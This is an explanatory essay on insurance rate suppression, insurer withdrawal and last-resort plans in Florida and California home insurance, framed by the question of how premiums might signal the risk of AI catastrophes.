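# Rate suppression, insurer exit and the pricing of AI catastrophe risk

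## What does an insurance premium say about risk, and who limits it?

An insurer agrees to pay for a possible future loss in return for a payment now, the premium. It has to judge how likely the loss is before setting the premium, so people who know little about a risk can learn something about it from what insurers charge. Insurance could therefore serve as a warning system for artificial intelligence. If the companies that build powerful AI bought cover against the disasters their systems might cause, a high premium would be a sign of danger. This warning would depend on the price, however, and governments often limit what insurers may charge. In Florida and California, insurers pulled back from home insurance under such limits, and public plans took on much of the risk. Economists have studied the effects of political limits on the price of home, car and workplace insurance. They seem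 not to have studied them for AI, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

### The parts of a premium

Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by fire and would cost $500,000 to rebuild. The expected loss is $5,000 (1% of $500,000), which is the average yearly claim cost per house if an insurer covered a great many such houses. The insurer also has to pay agents, office staff, taxes and damage inspectors, which comes to $1,500 for this house. Another $1,000, the capital cost, goes to the investors whose money would cover losses larger than the premiums collected. The total premium is $7,500.

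Outsiders most easily mistake the cost of capital for padding. Suppose the insurer covers 100 such houses, far enough apart that fires are independent. It collects $750,000 a year and spends $150,000 on expenses, which leaves $600,000, enough for one fire. But in roughly one year out of four, two or more houses burn and the insurer owes at least $1 million. Someone has to put up the difference in advance, and wants a return for risking it. Covering more houses reduces this problem if the fires are independent, but helps much less if one wildfire can destroy a whole town. Correlated losses of that kind are a large part of the difficulty of insuring AI risk.

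In *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024) priced Californian wildfire cover from the same components. They estimated that an insurer with 30% of the market in high-hazard areas needs about 18 cents to cover its cost of capital for each extra dollar of expected wildfire loss, which is close to the 20 cents for the invented house.

Actuaries, who calculate these prices, divide the premium a little differently. In June 2026 the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, published a draft paper, *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation*. In its formula, the premium is the sum of expected losses, the cost of settling claims, other expenses, and a provision for "profit and contingencies", which includes the cost of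 capital. Insurers invest premiums until claims fall due, and good returns let them reduce that provision. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the actuaries' professional body, holds that a rate, meaning the price per unit of cover, should provide for all of these costs and be based only on future costs. CAS (1988) defines a rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs". On this principle, an insurer may not charge next year's customers more to recover past losses.

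Suppose the regulator allows a premium of only $6,000 for the house. After expenses the insurer has $4,500 to cover an expected loss of $5,000, and nothing for its investors. Holding premiums below the level that covers expected loss, expenses and capital cost is called rate suppression. It can go unnoticed for a long time because in 99 years out of 100 the house does not burn and the insurer keeps the $4,500. The expected loss ratio, which is expected claims as a share of premiums, is also only 83%, so the policy looks profitable if expenses and capital cost are ignored.

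The insurer can accept the loss for a while and ask for a higher rate. It can instead reduce the cover until the allowed price is enough. If the policy pays at most $350,000, the expected loss drops to $3,500 and $6,000 covers the full cost again, but the owner bears the last $150,000. Or it can choose its customers. With expenses and capital cost unchanged, $6,000 is still enough for any house whose yearly chance of fire is 0.7% or less, so the insurer keeps those and refuses the rest. *Last Resort Insurance* (Taylor, Turland and Weill, 2025) focuses on this choice in its model of a price-regulated market, where companies cannot set the price but can see which customers cost more to insure than the price covers. *Homeowners Insurance* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) likewise reports that insurers may limit coverage or withdraw from the market where the risk is unacceptably high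 and they cannot charge enough to cover it.

### What people can learn from the price

Weill (2023) argued in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* that pricing disaster cover correctly matters because it creates the right incentives, starting with the buyer's, and ensures that insurers can pay their claims. Suppose the owner of the invented house can spend $10,000 on a fire-resistant roof that cuts the yearly chance of fire from 1% to 0.6%. The full premium then falls from $7,500 to $5,500, and the roof pays for itself in five years. Under the $6,000 limit, the roof saves the owner only $500 a year and takes twenty years to pay for itself.

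Investors compare the premiums an insurer collects with what it has promised to pay, and they have reason to move their money elsewhere when the price no longer rewards the risk. The public gets the roughest information about risk from premiums, but gets it for free. People can see without a fire model that identical cover costs twice as much on one hillside as on the next, and they have some reason to trust the price because the insurer loses money if it is too low.

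All of this holds only if the price follows the insurer's own estimate of future losses, plus expenses and the cost of capital, and the terms of cover stay the same. Someone who sees only the suppressed $6,000 premium can't tell that it is below the full price. If they take it for the full price, they will subtract $2,500 for expenses and capital and wrongly conclude that the house has a 0.7% chance of burning.

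Even a premium that nobody limits is an imprecise measure of risk. Boomhower and colleagues reconstructed what six large insurers would charge for 100,000 Californian homes. The five that operated statewide all averaged close to $2,400 a year, but the gap between the cheapest and most expensive offers for the same home averaged almost $1,500. The companies used wildfire information of very different quality, and most priced by group, so the owner of a safe house in a dangerous group paid for some of the neighbours' risk. One premium is therefore weak evidence of risk, and a dozen from insurers with different models would be much better if they moved the same way.

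When insurers cannot change their prices, people look for other signs of risk. Taylor and colleagues cite research on a Californian rule that for one year stopped insurers from dropping customers in and around areas hit by wildfire. Home buyers apparently took the rule as a sign of danger, and loan applications fell. Insurers' refusals to offer cover and a growing public plan can alert people in a similar way. These signs are less precise than a price, since a refusal shows that the insurer's cost is above the price limit but not whether the gap is $100 or $10,000.

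### The legal test and the filing systems

In the United States, the states regulate insurance prices, an arrangement Congress confirmed in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Nearly all of them require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. According to the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force, an excessive rate gives the insurer unreasonably high profits, and an inadequate one is too low to cover expected losses and expenses and keep the insurer solvent. Unfair discrimination means charging similar risks differently without an actuarial or other justification. Charging more for a wooden house than for a brick one is fair if wooden houses cost more to insure.

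The law as written forbids rate suppression as firmly as overcharging. The CAS considers that an actuarially sound estimate of all future costs, including the cost of capital, passes every part of the test. But the regulator and the insurer have to agree on the estimate. If the insurer's actuary puts the yearly chance of fire at 1% and the regulator's puts it at 0.7%, the regulator will sincerely regard $6,000 as the full price and $7,500 as excessive. The task force, which speaks for the regulators and defends their work, accepts that reasonable actuaries differ over trends, catastrophe provisions and profit. A few years of claims are enough to settle the argument for ordinary kitchen fires, but not for catastrophes, because a state can go twenty years without a major hurricane and still be at serious risk of one. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible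 disasters, but Weill thinks it is nearly impossible to assess the quality of their predictions. So regulators and insurers can dispute for decades whether a given limit is suppression or sensible restraint.

States also differ in when insurers must file new rates and whether they must wait for approval. Under prior approval, an insurer may not change its rates until the regulator agrees. Under file-and-use, it files the new rate first and may then charge it unless the regulator objects. Under use-and-file, it may charge the new rate at once and file it within a set number of days. GAO reports that, for 2018 to 2022, the US Treasury classified 15 states as prior approval, 23 and the District of Columbia as file-and-use, and 10 as use-and-file. Alaska and Wyoming fit none of the three. In California, the best-known prior-approval state, Proposition 103, which voters enacted in 1988, requires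 the Department of Insurance to approve most property and casualty rates before insurers use them, according to the department's *Rate Regulation Branch* page.

Florida's rules are looser in form. An insurer may file a rate either 90 days before using it or within 30 days afterwards, according to the NAIC's state-by-state chart, *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025). But the Florida Statutes' *Rate standards* (2025) contain the same three-part test, and add that rates should allow the insurer a reasonable return. Jones (2025), a former insurance commissioner of California, writes in *The Uninsurable Future* that Florida "has long declined to regulate rates", which the law does not support.

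Labels such as "file-and-use" are a poor guide to how tightly a state controls prices. Industry and regulators' associations told GAO that insurers in file-and-use states rarely charge a new rate before the regulator has approved it, partly because refunding thousands of customers later would be awkward. The NAIC chart lists Colorado as a file-and-use state for home insurance, yet it had the longest median approval time in the country in 2020–2024, at 331 days, followed by California at 305. Delay alone can suppress rates somewhat. If an insurer's costs are rising 10% a year, a rate that was exactly right on the day of filing is about 8% too low 305 days later.

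Rate regulation also depends on the size of the customer. Several states, including Georgia, Kansas, Pennsylvania and Virginia, do not require insurers to file rates for large commercial risks. Legislatures see less need to protect a corporation with its own lawyers and brokers than to protect a homeowner. A company that trains the most capable AI models would presumably count as a large commercial customer, so regulators in those states would not review its premium in advance. The chart shows no such exemption for California, where prior approval covers both commercial and personal lines.

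### Prices the regulator does not set

All these rules bind admitted insurers, which are those licensed by the state. A buyer they turn away can often go to a surplus lines insurer, which has no licence in that state but may cover hard-to-place risks there under much looser price regulation. Premiums are usually higher, and surplus lines insurers do not take part in the guaranty funds that pay claims, up to a limit, when a licensed insurer fails. Jones puts the surplus lines share of all US property and casualty premiums at 11% in 2022.

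Admitted insurers also pass on part of their own risk by buying insurance themselves, which is called reinsurance. A contract might oblige the reinsurer to pay for a hurricane's damage between $50 million and $150 million, leaving the insurer to pay the rest. Insurers can get a similar effect from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens. Reinsurers trade worldwide, and state regulators do not approve their prices as they approve a home insurer's. An admitted insurer's costs can therefore rise freely while it waits for permission to raise its own prices. Reinsurance also makes premiums a less reliable measure of local risk. The task force gives the example of a typhoon in Japan that drains reinsurers' funds and so raises home premiums in the United States, even though homes there are no more likely to be damaged.

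Most states have created an insurer of last resort for people whom private insurers refuse. GAO counted 35 states with such plans in August 2025. Florida's is called Citizens and California's is the FAIR Plan, short for Fair Access to Insurance Requirements, a name from the 1960s, when insurers were abandoning inner cities after riots. In Taylor and colleagues' model, everyone can have cover under strict price limits because a plan of this kind takes the houses that cost more to insure than the limit.

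A plan that insures the worst risks can run out of money after a disaster. It then covers the shortfall with an assessment, which is a charge on insurers or policyholders. Usually the state's private insurers pay in proportion to their market share, so a company with a fifth of the market owes $20 million of a $100 million shortfall. Jones considers this roughly fair because the insurers decided whom to send to the plan. In Florida and Louisiana, policyholders across the state pay the charge, including those who never used the plan. Under either arrangement, the cost of insuring the most dangerous houses can raise the bills for safer ones, which then partly reflect other people's risk.

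### Liability insurance

Most of the argument over suppressed prices concerns insurance for the policyholder's own property. Liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder does to others. When a driver injures a pedestrian, the driver's liability insurer pays the pedestrian and normally the driver's lawyers too. Home policies usually include a little liability cover, for example for a visitor who falls on the stairs. A property insurer that has paid for a burned house can sue whoever caused the fire, a right called subrogation, and the defendant's liability insurer may then have to pay.

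Cover against AI disasters would mostly be liability cover, which is harder to price than property cover. A house has an address and a rebuilding cost, and its owner knows within a day that it has burned. With liability, nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be or how many, claims can arrive years after the act that caused them, and the amount owed depends on what a court decides.

Liability insurance also changes what the premium measures. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of doing $500,000 of harm to strangers, so the expected harm is $5,000, the same as for the house. If a court would hold the company responsible half the time and the policy pays at most $200,000, the insurer's expected loss is 1% of half of $200,000, or $1,000. Even a perfectly informed insurer with no price limit would base its premium on that figure. Of the other $4,000 in expected harm, the injured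 bear $2,500 because no court makes anyone pay it, and the company bears $1,500 if it has the money.

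## What happened to home insurance in Florida?

Florida's home insurance market has gone through two crises since 2000. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, the state forced prices down. In the second crisis, from about 2020 to 2023, private insurers raised prices steeply, and lawsuits over claims caused much of the harm. The public bodies at the centre of both crises date from the years after a hurricane in 1992.

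### Hurricane Andrew and its aftermath

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and caused nearly $35 billion in insured losses, in 2023 dollars (Grace 2025, *Price Regulation and Its Effects on Insurance Markets*). Eight insurers failed, most of them small companies that operated only in Florida. Others raised their prices to reflect their revised view of hurricane risk, and several large insurers announced they would cut back in parts of the state or stop taking new customers.

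Legislators responded by forbidding insurers to drop more than 5% of their customers in a year, and regulators became stricter about prices. Grace compares the claim costs that an industry data bureau calculated for each part of the state with the costs that insurers built into their rates. In 1992 the two were close everywhere. By 1996 the costs in the rates were far below the bureau's, and the gap was widest in the south, where hurricane risk is greatest. An insurers' trade association published the study, and the bureau's figures were uncertain so soon after Andrew. Still, regulators would produce this pattern if they trimmed the largest increases.

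In 1993 the state created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund (the Cat Fund), which sells reinsurance to every home insurer in Florida. The state also set up an insurer of last resort that covered all of Florida. In 2002 it merged that insurer with an older pool that covered only wind damage in certain high-risk areas, forming Citizens. According to a 2007 newsletter from the law firm Foley & Lardner, Citizens originally accepted only owners whom no licensed insurer would cover at any price, and it had to match the highest rates in the private market, so nobody had a reason to prefer it.

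Florida paid private companies to take over policies from its insurance plans, to keep the plans small. The largest of these companies, the Poe group, became the state's second-largest home insurer and went bankrupt after the storms of 2004 and 2005. National insurers either left or moved their Florida business into separate subsidiaries such as State Farm Florida. Grace counts about 219 home insurers in the state in 1992 and 143 in 2007. Over the same years, the market share of companies that earned at least 90% of their home premiums in Florida rose from 14.5% to 83.3%. These companies had few home premiums from other states to help cover their losses in a bad Florida year.

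### The 2007 law

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 caused $36 billion of insured damage in Florida, according to Insurance Journal. Citizens could not cover its share, and in 2006 legislators gave it $715 million of tax money towards its deficit.

Florida's legislators also decided to let prices rise. According to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Property Insurance Legislation Enacted from 2006 to 2008*, the 2006 law would have let insurers in areas with enough competition raise rates by up to 5% on a statewide average, and the regulator could not have ruled the increase excessive. The law required the regulator to allow a profit in line with the hurricane risk an insurer kept, which amounts to a legal right to recover the cost of capital. Citizens had to charge enough to buy reinsurance against a very severe hurricane, in most cases one expected once in a hundred years.

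Some of these provisions never took effect. Premiums were already climbing fast, and affordability dominated the elections of autumn 2006. Charlie Crist won the governorship on a promise of lower insurance prices. In January 2007 the legislature passed HB 1A in a special session, by 116 votes to 2 in the House and 40 to 0 in the Senate.

HB 1A relied above all on the Cat Fund. Before 2007 the fund covered up to $16 billion of home insurers' hurricane losses in a year, once the insurers together had borne the first $6 billion. Foley & Lardner estimated that it charged 20% to 30% of the price of comparable private reinsurance. It could charge so little because it paid no federal tax and did not need investors' capital to back its coverage. If it ran out of money, the fund would borrow and repay the debt through a charge on nearly every property, car and liability policy in Florida. This shifted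 the cost of capital to future policyholders, who bore the risk that investors normally bear but were not paid for it.

HB 1A let insurers buy up to $12 billion of extra cover above the old limit each year from 2007 to 2009, with room for another $4 billion. The fund priced this extra cover at its average annual loss, with nothing added for capital. It estimated that loss at 2.32% of the amount covered, or about $278 million a year for the full $12 billion.

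Insurers then had to pass the savings on through a standard rate reduction, the "presumed factor", which the regulator calculated. Every insurer had to apply it, whether or not it had bought the extra cover. A company that distrusted the state's promise and kept its private reinsurance had to cut its price while its costs stayed the same. Customers of most companies were expected to save 21.8% on average, and State Farm's customers 7%, according to a document from the House majority whip's office. Insurance Journal reported that actual savings were smaller on average than politicians had promised. Five days after Crist signed the act, he and the Cabinet adopted an emergency rule that froze home insurance rates until the regulator approved the reduced ones. The rule also barred insurers from dropping customers before filing for the reduction.

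The state also tightened its ordinary control over rates. HB 1A suspended insurers' option to raise rates before filing them, and later laws extended the suspension for property insurance until the end of 2009, so a company had to file a new rate at least 90 days before using it. Insurers could no longer take a rejected rate to an arbitration panel. They could still ask for an administrative hearing, but the judge only recommended an outcome and the regulator issued the final order. Companies that sold car insurance in Florida and home insurance in other states had to sell home insurance in Florida too. In 2008 legislators repealed the 2006 rule that tied profit to hurricane risk, and told the regulator only to consider "a reasonable margin for profit and contingencies". But the same law gave insurers faster hearings and required the regulator to publish the assumptions behind its decisions.

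From 2007 to 2009 Florida could block a private insurer's rate increase before any customer paid it, and for a time it ordered every home insurer to lower its rates. It had even more power over Citizens, because the regulator set Citizens' rates itself and Citizens could not appeal. Jones's remark that Florida has long declined to regulate rates is therefore wrong for these years.

### The freeze at Citizens

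On 1 January 2007 Citizens raised homeowners' rates in its coastal high-risk account by an average of 23.1%. HB 1A cancelled the increase, ordered refunds and froze rates at their December 2006 level. It also repealed the requirement that Citizens charge enough to cover reinsurance, which would have raised rates in the same account by a further 56.5% on average. Legislators extended the freeze twice, to 1 January 2010. Throughout the freeze, the law still described the standard for Citizens' rates as "actuarially sound".

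Citizens' low prices mattered more because people who could get private insurance were also allowed to choose Citizens. Suppose the full price of insuring a coastal house is $3,000 and Citizens' frozen price is $2,000. Before HB 1A, a private offer of $3,000 made the owner ineligible for Citizens. Under HB 1A, a new applicant could choose Citizens unless a private insurer offered a price at most 25% above Citizens' price, or $2,500 in this example. A few months later legislators cut the margin to 15%, or $2,300, so a private insurer had to charge at least $700 less than the full price to keep the house out of Citizens. People already insured with Citizens could stay regardless of private offers.

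Citizens could sell below cost because other people would have to cover its losses. Under the 2008 rules, it would first cover a deficit by surcharging its own customers up to 15% for each of its three accounts. If that was not enough, private insurers would pay an assessment and recover it from their customers. Finally, Citizens would borrow and repay the debt through a multi-year charge on most property and casualty policies in the state. HB 1A had extended these charges to more types of policy, including car insurance, which raised the premiums they could draw on from about $8.2 billion to $35 billion a year. A $1 billion shortfall would cost each payer about 3% of a year's premium instead of 12%. The smaller charge was easier to bear and harder to notice, and part of it fell on drivers who owned no house. The 2005 deficit, which the $715 million of tax money only partly covered, led to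 a surcharge on policyholders outside Citizens from 2007 to 2015.

When the freeze was about to end, the News Service of Florida's *Insurance Doctrine Shifting Back Toward Market* (2009) quoted Representative Ron Reagan as saying, "What we're doing is we're gambling." Representative Bryan Nelson, who had voted for the law, said that a storm would have made it "a disaster". No hurricane came ashore in Florida from 2006 to 2015. Citizens' rates in the high-risk accounts began to rise again in January 2010, by about 5% on average, under a new law that limited increases to 10%.

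### State Farm Florida

In July 2008 State Farm Florida, the largest private home insurer in the state, asked to raise its rates by an average of 47.1%, and the regulator refused. Early in 2009 State Farm announced that it would leave the Florida home insurance market over several years. Colodny Fass' *Information on State Farm Florida's Rate History, Loss Ratios, Policy Count* (2009) lists the rejected request among the documents on the company's withdrawal.

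The obvious place for State Farm's customers to find insurance was Citizens, the state's largest home insurer, which depended on other policyholders to cover its losses. According to Grace, legislators were alarmed enough to pass a bill that let large insurers set their own prices. Crist vetoed it, arguing that companies would pick out the profitable customers. In December 2009 State Farm agreed to stay in return for a 14.8% increase and permission to drop up to 125,000 policies. It had originally asked for 47.1%, which was its own estimate of what it needed, and companies have reason to ask for more than they expect to get. But the regulator first refused any increase and then allowed almost a third of the request, so by the state's own later judgment the rate it had tried to keep in place was too low.

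### Lawsuits and insolvencies, 2020 to 2023

By 2020 insurers could again raise a rate before filing it, though they risked having to refund any part the regulator found excessive. The state still examined large increases closely, and today it holds a public hearing on any above 15%, according to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Florida Property Insurance Market*. Private insurers raised their rates sharply in these years, which they could hardly have done under the 2007 rules.

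A large part of the cost came from lawsuits. Florida law had long required insurers to pay a customer's legal fees if the customer won a suit, but customers who lost did not have to pay the insurer's. Owners could also sign a claim over to a contractor, who could then sue the insurer directly. This practice, called assignment of benefits, gave roofers and water-damage firms a reason to fight over the size of every bill.

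In 2021 Florida accounted for 6.9% of the homeowners' claims opened in the country but 76% of the homeowners' insurance lawsuits, according to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Property Insurance Stability Report* (2026). It had about 43 times as many lawsuits per claim as the rest of the country. Lawsuits also make claims more expensive to handle. Among Florida claims closed in 2025, investigation, lawyers and other handling cost insurers an average of $15,257 for a claim with a lawsuit and $2,044 for one without.

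Lawsuits are often filed long after the damage, so insurers had trouble estimating what they already owed. Their first estimates for claims from 2022 proved $224 million too low after a year and $772 million too low after two. Reinsurers charge more when they cannot predict a loss, and Florida's insurers depend on them heavily. In one of the regulator's 2025 stress tests, which simulated three historical hurricanes in a single season, reinsurers would have paid all but $18.4 billion of $78.1 billion in losses. Higher reinsurance prices therefore affect these companies much more than they would a national insurer with large capital of its own.

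Many of the companies were also young and thinly capitalised. The state had encouraged them with payments for taking policies from Citizens and, from 2006, with loans of up to $25 million to insurers that raised new capital. These companies could not get a rating from A.M. Best, the best-known insurance rater. This could have kept their customers from getting mortgages, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, require the insurer to hold an acceptable rating. Fannie and Freddie agreed to accept other raters, which in Florida mainly meant Demotech, a smaller firm whose ratings let these insurers keep selling to people with mortgages. Grace reports that some regard the alternative raters' standards as lower. Ten insurers became insolvent during the crisis, which gives that view some support, although a company with sound capital on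 paper could also have failed under the combination of lawsuits, Hurricane Ian in 2022 and more expensive reinsurance.

Many policyholders then moved to Citizens because private rates had soared, while the law limited how fast Citizens could raise its own (Rabb 2026, *Florida Citizens' CEO Cerio to Step Down in January*). Citizens passed 1.4 million policies in September 2023, making it by far the largest property insurer in Florida. Its rates were still catching up when it proposed an average increase of 13.5% for 2025 on its main homeowners' policies outside the coastal account, while private insurers were asking for almost no increase on average.

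### The lawsuit reforms

Legislators restricted assignment of benefits in 2019, and in 2021 they required customers to notify an insurer before suing over a claim. In May 2022 they limited customers' ability to pass contractors their right to recover lawyers' fees, and let insurers recover costs from customers who sued without giving notice. A second law, in December 2022, ended the one-sided fee rule for home insurance claims, barred assignment of benefits on new policies and cut the time insurers have to pay or deny a claim from 90 days to 60. In 2023 legislators repealed most of what remained of the fee rule for other kinds of insurance.

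Lawsuits against home insurers fell by 23% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. On preliminary figures, Florida's share of the country's homeowners' suits fell to 41% in 2025, but the state still had about 14 times as many suits per claim as elsewhere. The regulator credits the 2022 reforms with the market's recovery. They probably deserve much of the credit, but the number of suits had already peaked in 2021, and no named storm made landfall in Florida in 2025. Some customers had good reason to sue. After Hurricanes Ian and Idalia, the regulator examined how insurers had handled claims in 16 cases and penalised ten companies.

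### Florida in late 2026

Citizens Property Insurance counted 216,432 policies on 30 October 2026, down from 568,914 a year earlier (Citizens Property Insurance, *Policies in Force*, 2025). By early December the number had dropped to 196,000 (Sczesny, *Citizens CEO Tim Cerio to step down as insurer's policy count falls*, 2026). Most of the customers who left went to private companies that took over their policies, about 199,000 of them in October 2025 alone (News4JAX, *Citizens Insurance no longer Florida's largest property insurer after major policy drop*, 2025). An owner who receives a comparable private offer within 20% of the Citizens price now generally has to leave, whereas HB 1A let existing customers turn down any offer.

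Citizens still holds the policies that private insurers want least. In March 2026 it had about 1% of ordinary homeowners' policies but 57% of wind-only policies.

The regulator has approved 21 new property and casualty insurers since the reforms. At least twelve are exchanges, in which the policyholders insure one another. In 2025 and 2026 the regulator asked legislators for more oversight of exchanges. Eleven companies were under enhanced monitoring in mid-2026, but the regulator had referred none for insolvency proceedings since March 2023.

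Rates have stopped rising but remain high. Over the 180 days to September 2026, insurers requested an average decrease of 0.3%. That month the regulator approved four cuts averaging 7% for 62,000 policies, according to *Florida OIR Approves Four More HO Rate Cuts as Citizens Keeps Shrinking* (Rabb, 2026). Citizens cut prices for its main homeowners' policies by an average of 8.8% in 2026. The average private premium including wind cover was still $3,736.

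Mass withdrawals appear to have stopped, though the evidence is indirect because the regulator's half-yearly report gives no total for nonrenewals. A plan to drop more than 10,000 policies within 12 months or a request for a rate increase above 15% triggers a referral to the regulator's monitoring unit. None of the 25 referrals the unit received between December 2025 and June 2026 was for either reason. The notable nonrenewals of 2026 came from Citizens, which sent a new wave of notices around September, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Citizens cuts policy count to 270,000 amid non-renewal push*.

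Florida-based insurers paid 83 cents in claims and expenses per dollar of premium in 2025, their best result in more than a decade. No hurricane hit the state that year, so almost any price would have looked adequate. Hurricane Isaias, which reached the Panhandle in October 2026, had caused $735 million of insured losses by early November, according to WUWF's *Insured losses from Isaias reach $735 million* (2026). The three storms in the $78.1 billion stress test would cost more than a hundred times as much.

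## What happened to home insurance in California?

Florida's strictest price controls lasted about three years. California's price controls began in 1988, when voters passed Proposition 103, and regulators kept much the same rules for pricing wildfire risk until the end of 2024. By then the state's largest home insurer had stopped taking new customers.

### Proposition 103 and its rules

In 1988, California voters angry about the price of car insurance passed a ballot measure that ordered insurers to cut rates by 20%, made the insurance commissioner an elected official and required insurers to get state approval before changing rates on most property and casualty insurance. Members of the public may challenge an insurer's rate filing, and the insurer pays the fees of challengers who contribute substantially to the decision. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote the measure, also founded Consumer Watchdog,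 an advocacy group that has brought many of these challenges.

The proposition gave insurers a reason to ask for small increases. If a company wants more than 7% on home or car policies and a consumer requests a hearing in time, the commissioner must hold one. The company then has to defend its figures before a judge, often against a consumer group as well as the state, which can take many months. Many companies therefore ask for slightly less than 7%. Farmers, the second-largest home insurer in the state, asked for 6.99% in a recent filing, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Farmers to remove cap on writing new homeowners coverage in California*. The state approved 6.9% for USAA, which insures military families, and the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance surge expanding options for Californians in wildfire distressed areas* (2026) called that figure "on par with thousands of other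 rate approvals" over 30 years.

An insurer that needs to raise rates by 30% can do it with four increases of 6.9%. At California's median approval time of 305 days, four filings made one after another would take more than three years, while costs kept rising. The state could approve increases above 7%. It let State Farm raise home rates by 20% in March 2024 and Allstate by 34% later that year, but both had already stopped selling new policies.

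Two other rules mattered at least as much for wildfire. Insurers had to base the catastrophe part of a home premium on their average losses over at least 20 years, not on a model's forecast. They also could not charge customers for reinsurance, except for a few kinds of cover such as earthquake. Commissioners wrote both rules into regulations to carry out the proposition, so a later commissioner could change them without another public vote. State Farm (2026), in a running statement on its Californian business, blurs the difference between the proposition and the regulations by blaming "Outdated California insurance regulations like Proposition 103".

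The 20-year rule had a reasonable purpose. It kept one terrible fire from doubling everybody's premium. It also relied on claims the regulator could count, whereas private firms own the wildfire models, which outsiders have trouble checking. If a risk stays level, a long average of past losses is a fair estimate of next year's loss.

### Why a 20-year average falls behind

Wildfire risk has risen. Suppose, ignoring inflation, that the expected wildfire loss on a house was $220 twenty years ago and rose by $20 every year, reaching $600 last year. The average over those twenty years is $410, roughly the expected loss a decade ago. This year the expected loss is $620, so an insurer that must base its price on the average may charge only 66 cents for each dollar of wildfire loss it should expect.

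Next year the $220 drops out of the average and the $620 comes in, so the charge rises to $430, but the expected loss rises to $640. The insurer stays $210 short for as long as the risk climbs at the same pace, and falls further behind if it climbs faster. Even if the risk stopped rising today, the average would take twenty years to catch up.

Actual fire losses vary much more from year to year than this. Suppose claims come to $100 per house in an ordinary year and $3,000 in a year with a great fire, and that the chance of a great fire has risen from one year in 40 to one in ten. The expected loss is now $390. An insurer with no great fire in its twenty-year record can charge only $100. One great fire raises the charge to $245 and a second raises it to $390, so homeowners' bills would fully reflect the higher risk only after two great fires.

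The formula can also lead insurers to overcharge. If the chance were still one in 40, the expected loss would be about $173, but an insurer that had just been through a major fire could charge $245 for the next two decades. An average of old claims also cannot reflect forest thinning or new fire-resistant roofs, while a model can in principle.

The reinsurance rule added to the shortfall. If an insurer pays a reinsurer $300 per house and gets back $200 on average, the other $100, called the net cost of reinsurance, pays for the reinsurer's expenses and capital. California's formula allowed insurers some return on capital, based largely on industry averages, but left out this $100. A company could absorb the $100, insure fewer houses near the forest, or buy less reinsurance and run a greater risk of failing.

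### The fires of 2017 and 2018 and State Farm's withdrawal

These rules caused little trouble while fires were small. Insurers paid about $12 billion for the fires of late 2017 and about $12 billion more for those of November 2018, which destroyed the town of Paradise. Under a 20-year average, a $12 billion year adds only about $600 million a year to what insurers can charge across the state. Insurers began to drop customers in wooded areas, and the state responded with its one-year ban on nonrenewals near recent fires. Allstate stopped selling new home policies in 2022.

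State Farm followed in May 2023, blaming construction costs, its growing exposure to catastrophes and "a challenging reinsurance market", as quoted in WGLT's *State Farm to stop selling new homeowners policies in California* (2023). A company that can raise its prices freely can usually pass on such costs, so the statement fits the view that rate limits drove State Farm out. It also fits the view that State Farm simply insured too many houses in one dangerous state. In March 2024 State Farm announced that it would drop the 30,000 home policies with the greatest catastrophe risk. Including other policies, mostly on apartment buildings, the total was 72,000, a figure that ProgramBusiness' *State Farm Agreement Allows 17% Home Insurance Rate Increase to Continue* also gives.

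State Farm insures more than a million Californian homes through a subsidiary, State Farm General. State Farm says that over nine years the subsidiary paid out $1.26 for every dollar of premium and lost more than $5 billion. By the end of 2024 its capital was about a quarter of what it had been in 2016. The $5 billion leaves out investment income, and the nine years include the fires of 2017 and 2018, so the figure is weak evidence about a normal year. Insurers and consumer advocates dispute how profitable Californian home insurance has been over longer periods. Regulators did allow some increases, since State Farm's average home premium in California doubled between 2020 and 2024, according to ProgramBusiness, which cites regulatory filings. State Farm responds that premiums in the state are still below the national average despite the greater risk.

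### The FAIR Plan and the Los Angeles fires

Many of the owners whom insurers turned away went to the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, which grew from about 140,000 policies in 2018 to over 610,000 in June 2025. It sells basic cover, chiefly against fire, up to $3 million for a home, and owners have to buy a second policy to cover theft or burst pipes. They therefore had little reason to choose it over an ordinary policy, unlike the Floridians who could move to Citizens for a lower price. Claims Journal's *Luxury Homes Are Raising Risks for California's Insurer of Last Resort* (2026) attributes some of the growth to very expensive neighbourhoods, including Beverly Hills, Malibu and Bel Air.

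Two fires in the Los Angeles area burned down almost 17,000 buildings in January 2025. By the end of July, insurers had paid more than $20.4 billion on over 80,000 claims. The FAIR Plan did not have enough money for its share, so the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, approved a $1 billion assessment on insurers, the first in about three decades. State Farm General, the largest insurer in the market, owed over $165 million of it.

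Insurers may recover up to half of an assessment from their customers if the commissioner agrees. State Farm did this by charging homeowners 1.13% of their premium at each of two successive renewals, or about $68 in all for someone who pays $3,000 a year. Its other personal customers paid 2.25% once. Insurers paid the rest of the assessment from their own capital.

State Farm's bill also suggests why an insurer can gain financially by dropping a house. If State Farm insures the house and it burns, the company owes the whole claim. If the owner moves to the FAIR Plan, State Farm owes about 16.5 cents of each dollar that the plan cannot pay, and can ask its customers for half of that. It also loses the premium, but that loss is small when rates are suppressed. Other insurers owe the remaining 83.5 cents for a house they never agreed to cover. This probably gives every company some reason to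 hold a smaller share of the Californian market as the plan grows.

State Farm expected to owe about $7.6 billion on its own policies for the Los Angeles fires, but to bear only about $212 million of this after reinsurance, most of which came from its parent, State Farm Mutual. This complicates the case for including reinsurance costs in premiums, because part of what Californians pay would go to another company in the same group, at a price that no outside buyer has tested. But the parent did take on billions of dollars in losses, and an unrelated reinsurer would also have charged for that.

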